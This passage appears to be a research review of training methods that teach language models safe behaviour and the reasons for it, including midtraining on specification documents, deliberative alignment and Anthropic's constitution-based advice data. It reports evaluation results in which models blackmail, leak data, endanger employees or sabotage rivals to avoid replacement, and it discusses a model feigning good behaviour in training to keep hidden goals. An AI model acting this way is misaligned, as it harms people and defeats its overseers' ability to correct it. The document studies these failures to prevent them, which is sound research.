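
Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, teach the model to work through requests instead of describing how an AI behaves. They start with about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them safe and 23% unsafe. For each one, the base model fills in a document with seven headings:

- the task
- the core goal
- relevant knowledge
- key constraints
- possible consequences
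- the best feasible path
- how to verify the claims

It then writes out its reasoning and an answer based on the document. For a mathematics problem, the best path is a way to solve it. For a disguised attempt to steal a password, the consequences include loss of privacy, and the best path leads to legitimate account recovery.

Qwen3-32B judges whether the reasoning is coherent, faithful to the document, and consistent with a reference answer and a safety label. The method keeps the best candidate if it scores at least 4 out of 5, and otherwise has the model try again. The base model then trains on the accepted documents and worked answers, about 200 million tokens in all.

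After midtraining, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, while its average score on general tasks rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The researchers then tuned it on about 10,000 general examples with no safety data, and harmful requests succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 11.6% after the same kind of tuning without midtraining. In a reinforcement learning test on the 4-billion-parameter version, leaving out safety data and rewards lowered the ordinary model's safety score by 13.2 points and the midtrained model's by 1.4.

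Midtraining instead on data from *Safety Pretraining* gave a rate of 15.9% after general tuning, and data from *Alignment Pretraining* gave 18.0%. The comparison puts both datasets at a disadvantage, because Maini and colleagues designed the *Safety Pretraining* data for use throughout pretraining, and the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* are more about an AI's own deception and ambition than about harmful requests from users.

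With only unsafe prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model complied with no harmful requests but also refused many harmless ones. A mix in which about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe gave the best compromise.

In another comparison, the researchers used the worked answers alone, without the documents. When these were used as ordinary instruction tuning data, the 4-billion-parameter model complied with 22.8% of harmful requests, no better than with standard tuning. Using them as midtraining data instead reduced the rate to 7.5%. Both runs used the same answers, so the difference must come from how the runs trained the model. One possible cause is that midtraining included the prompts in the loss, while instruction tuning usually leaves them out.

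### How much human annotation is left?

None of these methods needs annotators to compare responses, but all of them rely on human judgement at some stage. Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. In *Safety Pretraining*, GPT-4o mini rated the text, and the researchers read examples across the range of scores to work out how to rewrite harmful text.

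*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to using no annotation. People wrote the articles and the textbook for other purposes, and models wrote the questions and documents, at a cost of about $500 per billion tokens. But someone still has to decide which action is aligned. In one question, an AI in a hospital believes that a treatment outside its authorised scope would be better for the patient. The "aligned" answer is to stay within its scope and be open about the limits of its advice. This is a judgement about values, though one many people would agree with, and Claude Opus 4.5 made it when it wrote the question. A developer that trained on thousands of such documents without reviewing them would be letting another company's model set its scoring criteria.

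*Safety Mid-Training* uses much more existing annotation. Each prompt came with a safety label, a reference answer, and notes on relevant facts and likely consequences, all of which the base model saw while writing the training text. The researchers took the prompts from public datasets, so the method needs little new annotation. The largest source was Alpaca, with 52,000 machine-written prompts, followed by BeaverTails, a collection of human preference data on safety, with 43,000. People also wrote the 15,000 instructions from Dolly and the 9,000 problems from GSM8K. The base model's training text worked about as well as text written by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both models had the reference answers.

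### A replacement or an extra stage?

So far, these methods add a stage to the pipeline without replacing any. The models in *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining* still needed ordinary instruction tuning to become usable assistants, and that tuning could weaken the effects of the earlier training. Without a system prompt, the aligned model's misalignment rate rose from 9% to 13% after tuning. The researchers attribute the rise to the safety examples in the tuning data, which covered toxic content and misuse but not deception or power-seeking. Developers who add an early stage still have to make the later stages consistent with it.

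Starting alignment before instruction tuning might be worthwhile even if later training could reach the same scores. A model that begins tuning with an unwanted goal and recognises that it is in training might behave well only to keep that goal from being changed. If the base model's expectations are already close to what the developer wants, it has less to hide. *Alignment Pretraining* raises this possibility but does not test it.

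The early stage in *Safety Mid-Training* already contains much of what instruction tuning would normally supply. Half of its training records are prompts with reasoning and answers, laid out as conversations, and training on these alone worked nearly as well as training on them and the documents together. A further round of balanced instruction tuning still lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 4.9% to 3.4%.

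## Does teaching the reasons work better than showing examples?

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive, so a model can learn the wrong one. Some developers therefore also train models on a specification, a document that states how the model should behave and often why. In the experiments so far, examples worked much better when the responses gave reasons, and documents explaining the reasons helped further. But later training on a small number of examples of the opposite behaviour could undo much of what the model had learned from the documents.

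### Learning the text of the rules

Constitutional AI used written principles to produce revised answers and preference labels, but the final model learned only from those outputs and had to infer the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules directly. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model prompts that raised safety questions, with the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt. The model reasoned about the rules in writing before it answered. A reward model that was also given the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the specification from the prompts and tuned the model on the remaining examples. In these examples the rules appeared only in the reasoning, so the model had to learn to recall them.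 Finally, reinforcement learning with the same reward model taught it to use this reasoning more effectively.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in ROT13, a simple cipher, for a payment method the police can't trace. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

People wrote the specification but did not write or label any of the reasoning or answers. OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 reasoned at length before answering and the other models did not. Later experiments measure its contribution better by using it as a baseline.

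### The cheese experiment

One of those experiments comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026). Li and colleagues first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it, then on chats that show the desired behaviour.

Their simplest test uses chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. The researchers wrote one specification for each explanation. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first and another on documents about the second, then tuned both on the same cheese chats.

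The two copies learned different values. The first preferred the more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had not covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, suggests why this could happen. Let $A$ and $B$ be two motives that might explain the training examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$, which together make up the data $D$. If each motive makes the examples independent of one another, then

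$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds of $A$ against $B$ after training, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The cheese chats are about equally likely under either motive, so every factor in the product is close to 1 and the chats barely change the odds set by the documents. Examples that favour one motive would change the odds quickly. If the documents make $A$ 100 times as likely as $B$, two examples that are each 10 times as likely under $B$ as under $A$ bring the odds back to even. Models don't literally apply this rule, but it is a useful guide to when documents should matter.

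### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does harm to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can then prevent this, for example by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The specification for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The tuning chats were single exchanges without email or tools. The table shows how often two instruction-tuned Qwen models took a harmful action.

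| Added training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with reasoning, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Using the documents and chats together worked far better than using either alone. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many chats to reach the same misalignment rate. But increasing the number of chats to 80,000 brought Qwen3's rate almost to zero without the documents. At least for this model and test, enough examples with reasoning could replace the documents.

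Training on documents and then on chats without written reasoning worked better than training only on chats with reasoning. This may be another advantage of the documents for developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They may prefer not to train on that reasoning directly, in case doing so makes it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

The most direct test of reasons compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to prevent one error, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. For Qwen3, it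 fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

### What Claude 4's training lacked

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used related methods on its commercial models. The work began with the Claude 4 family, whose largest model had resorted to blackmail in simulated office work.

The researchers considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident. Training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

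The researchers concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents. They think that in a blackmail scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

Two findings support this explanation. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI character wasn't named Claude, as if the safety training were tied to that name. Further reinforcement learning also improved the models' behaviour, which is hard to explain if that training was teaching them to misbehave.

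Differences in format also explained part of the gap. The researchers took existing chat exercises containing harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were no use for the task. Mixing in these exercises still produced a small but significant improvement on the agent tests.

### Good conduct, with and without reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical option. Across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, its average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

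They then changed how the assistant wrote its responses by adding an instruction during data generation to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. As before, they kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but it now discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

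The published excerpts show the difference. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that assesses ship repairs could sabotage a rival system. The AI spends most of its response on vessel safety and the coming contest with the rival, then briefly says it won't commit sabotage. In one of the new transcripts, an AI could alter performance data to avoid losing out under an unfair measure. The AI explains that this would be falsifying records, acknowledges that the measure is unfair, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

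This result is strong evidence that the content of a good response matters as well as the choice it ends in. But it doesn't completely separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the conduct, because the assistant in the second excerpt also acts more constructively, and the added instruction probably produced more of that behaviour throughout the data. A cleaner test would remove the reasons from the new transcripts and leave the actions unchanged.

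Even when the training data includes reasons, a model trained on scenarios that resemble a test may score well only because it has learned to handle that kind of scenario. Anthropic used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those scenarios.

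### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The best dataset looked quite different from the tests. In each conversation, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asked the assistant for advice. The user faced the dilemma, and the assistant had no tools and nothing at stake.

In one example, a security engineer for a power grid works under a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, and the engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because the decision should involve the operations team, senior management and perhaps regulators. It suggests letting easily reversed measures run automatically, keeping human approval for serious ones, and speeding up the approval process.

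Kutasov and colleagues produced the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. A model invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message, with guidance on common faults, and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
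6. Claude reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with ethical reasons.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
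| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More test-like scenarios with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. This result is more persuasive than the 1% figure because none of the datasets was designed to resemble that assessment.

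The researchers then left out individual steps. Without the fourth, which improved the user's message, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the result with every step included. Without the sixth, the final rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas was therefore not enough by itself, even when the assistant wrote the advice under an instruction to follow the constitution.

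That test shows that matching the answers closely to the constitution matters, but it doesn't show which changes in the rewrite made the difference. The rewrite may have helped by improving the reasons, the recommendations or both.

Models wrote all the conversations in this dataset, and no annotator compared responses. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution, which guided the scenarios and the final answers. They also wrote the guidance for the fourth step after noticing that the simulated users introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and wrote more neatly than real people. Deciding what to change took human judgement, but far less labour than writing thousands of answers.

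### Documents and stories

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, in a form of midtraining similar to Li and colleagues'. Claude wrote these documents as imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, some of them critical of the constitution. The models learned the constitution's contents better from them than from the same information in question-and-answer form. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from such texts in pretraining, while chats that state unfamiliar facts may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

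A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AI characters, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration described how the character set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. None of them was written to match the blackmail test. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

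The experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, although memorising a constitution is different from following it. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. Even Claude Opus 4.5, however, still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. Other changes to training contributed to that score, so teaching the reasons doesn't fully explain it. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their tests cover only some situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

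### A charter for assigning crews

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examined something close to that last limitation. Its experiments used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk might follow a charter, which never mentions cost and ranks crews by rules such as giving priority to those with fewer voyages that year, or it might choose the cheapest crew.

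They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. They then tested it on assignments where the two pointed to different crews. The model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a version trained on unrelated documents. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples.

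The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with assignments in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The charter documents still had some effect, since the figure was 5% without them. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the figure from 13% to only 17%. The reverse experiment gave a less extreme result. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% after 164 examples favouring the charter.

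The 164 examples are just 2% of the data, but they are its only evidence about the clerk's motive. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, so by Bayes' rule we should expect a large change. But Bayes' rule doesn't fully explain another test, in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured the lowest price. If the effects of the two sets had simply cancelled out, the documents should still have decided the outcome, but most of the documents' benefit disappeared.

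A developer who only interviewed the model would have found almost no sign of the change. After seeing the 164 examples, the model knew the charter as well as before and was about as likely to say that it preferred following rules to making a profit.

The tuning method also mattered. When the researchers replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, the documents had much less influence on a version of Gemma that answered without reasoning first. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

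### Rules without demonstrations

A specification would be especially useful if it could guide a model in situations that no example covers. To test this, the researchers tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

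Even this modest effect came partly from examples inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific assignment, while the rest only described the charter and its purpose. In a separate test with ambiguous tuning data, the full set raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's adherence to the charter from 22% to 65%. An equal amount of text without worked examples raised it to only 37%.

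The results were worse in a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4. The documents taught eight rules, such as writing "AND" in capitals, and the tuning examples demonstrated four of them. Before tuning on those examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four in 75% of the problems designed to require them. This fell to 68% after 256 tuning examples and 50% after 1,024, possibly because solutions that never use a rule teach the model to write code without it.

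The researchers also repeated the cheese experiment with six models. To separate the documents' effect on what a model learns from the cheese chats from any direct effect on its values, they calculated

$$\Delta = \big[T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}}\big] - \big[T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big]$$

Here $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, and the subscripts give what it trained on. A positive $\Delta$ means that the documents had a larger effect when the chats followed. Testing six models on two values gave 12 estimates, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. Llama showed the effect only for pro-American values, and a Mistral model showed it only for affordability. The effect exists but is inconsistent in models this small.

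The agentic misalignment result held up better. On Li and colleagues' own trained models, the researchers measured misalignment rates close to the published ones. They then trained new versions of Qwen2.5 on chats, 2% of which opposed the specification. The midtrained version's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, while the version without midtraining had a rate of 65%. Midtraining lowered the rate at every share of opposing chats they tried, but at 20%, even the midtrained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, as often as the original instruction-tuned model.

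### Why the results differ

The charter experiment is a poor test of Anthropic's most successful dataset because the experiment's demonstrations are single lines that name a crew, while the advice conversations explain each recommendation at length. Adding a stock phrase about the charter to each response made little difference, but the phrase didn't explain why that crew was chosen.

The charter's rules are also partly arbitrary. If two crews are otherwise tied, the one with more deferrals that quarter goes first, which doesn't follow from a general commitment to fairness. But a model that understands why blackmail is wrong can draw on what it learned about coercion and trust in pretraining. Reasons may help most where the model already knows a lot about the subject, which would favour ethics over invented rules. No experiment has directly compared teaching reasons for ethics with teaching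 reasons for invented rules.

The evidence on documents looks more consistent when later training is taken into account. Li and colleagues needed both documents and examples to get their best results. OpenAI's March 2026 experiment found no overall gain on agent tests. Its stories included why the AI had rejected the alternative, but nothing later in training reinforced the lesson. In Anthropic's experiments, later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with the documents. The improvements in *Alignment Pretraining* also lasted through later tuning. The sharp reversals in the stress tests came when later examples contradicted the documents.

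Real training data is likely to contain such contradictions. For example, preference labels that favour agreeable answers would work against a specification that calls for honesty. Developers who use a specification therefore still need to check that their examples and rewards are consistent with it.

Other experiments support a cautious view of midtraining. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120-billion-parameter base model that AI systems behave unsafely only when a special marker is present. They then tuned the model on harmful advice with the marker in the prompt, and tested it without the marker. On tests unrelated to the advice, its misalignment rate was 17%, against 41% for a model that had the same prompts but no special midtraining. The effect did not reliably appear in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Simply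 telling the model during tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that behaviour can also generalise widely without documents that explain it. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits produced improvements that extended beyond the training subjects and persisted under adversarial pressure. Training on varied, well-chosen scenarios may therefore provide some of the benefit that other researchers have sought from explanations.

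The researchers acknowledge that their stress tests cover a few model families in simple invented settings, and that most results come from a single training run. They based their methods on public information and expect leading developers to have more effective, undisclosed ones. Anthropic's results come from production-scale models and broader tests, but outsiders can't repeat them without its training system. The stress tests are better evidence of how midtraining can fail than of how often it fails in commercial models.

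OpenAI is moving in the same direction as Anthropic. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

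A specification used in this way has to work as teaching material as well as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI's spec still consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. He also objects that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases. Used as training data, they would have the same weakness as the cheese chats, because a model could answer them all correctly for the wrong reason.
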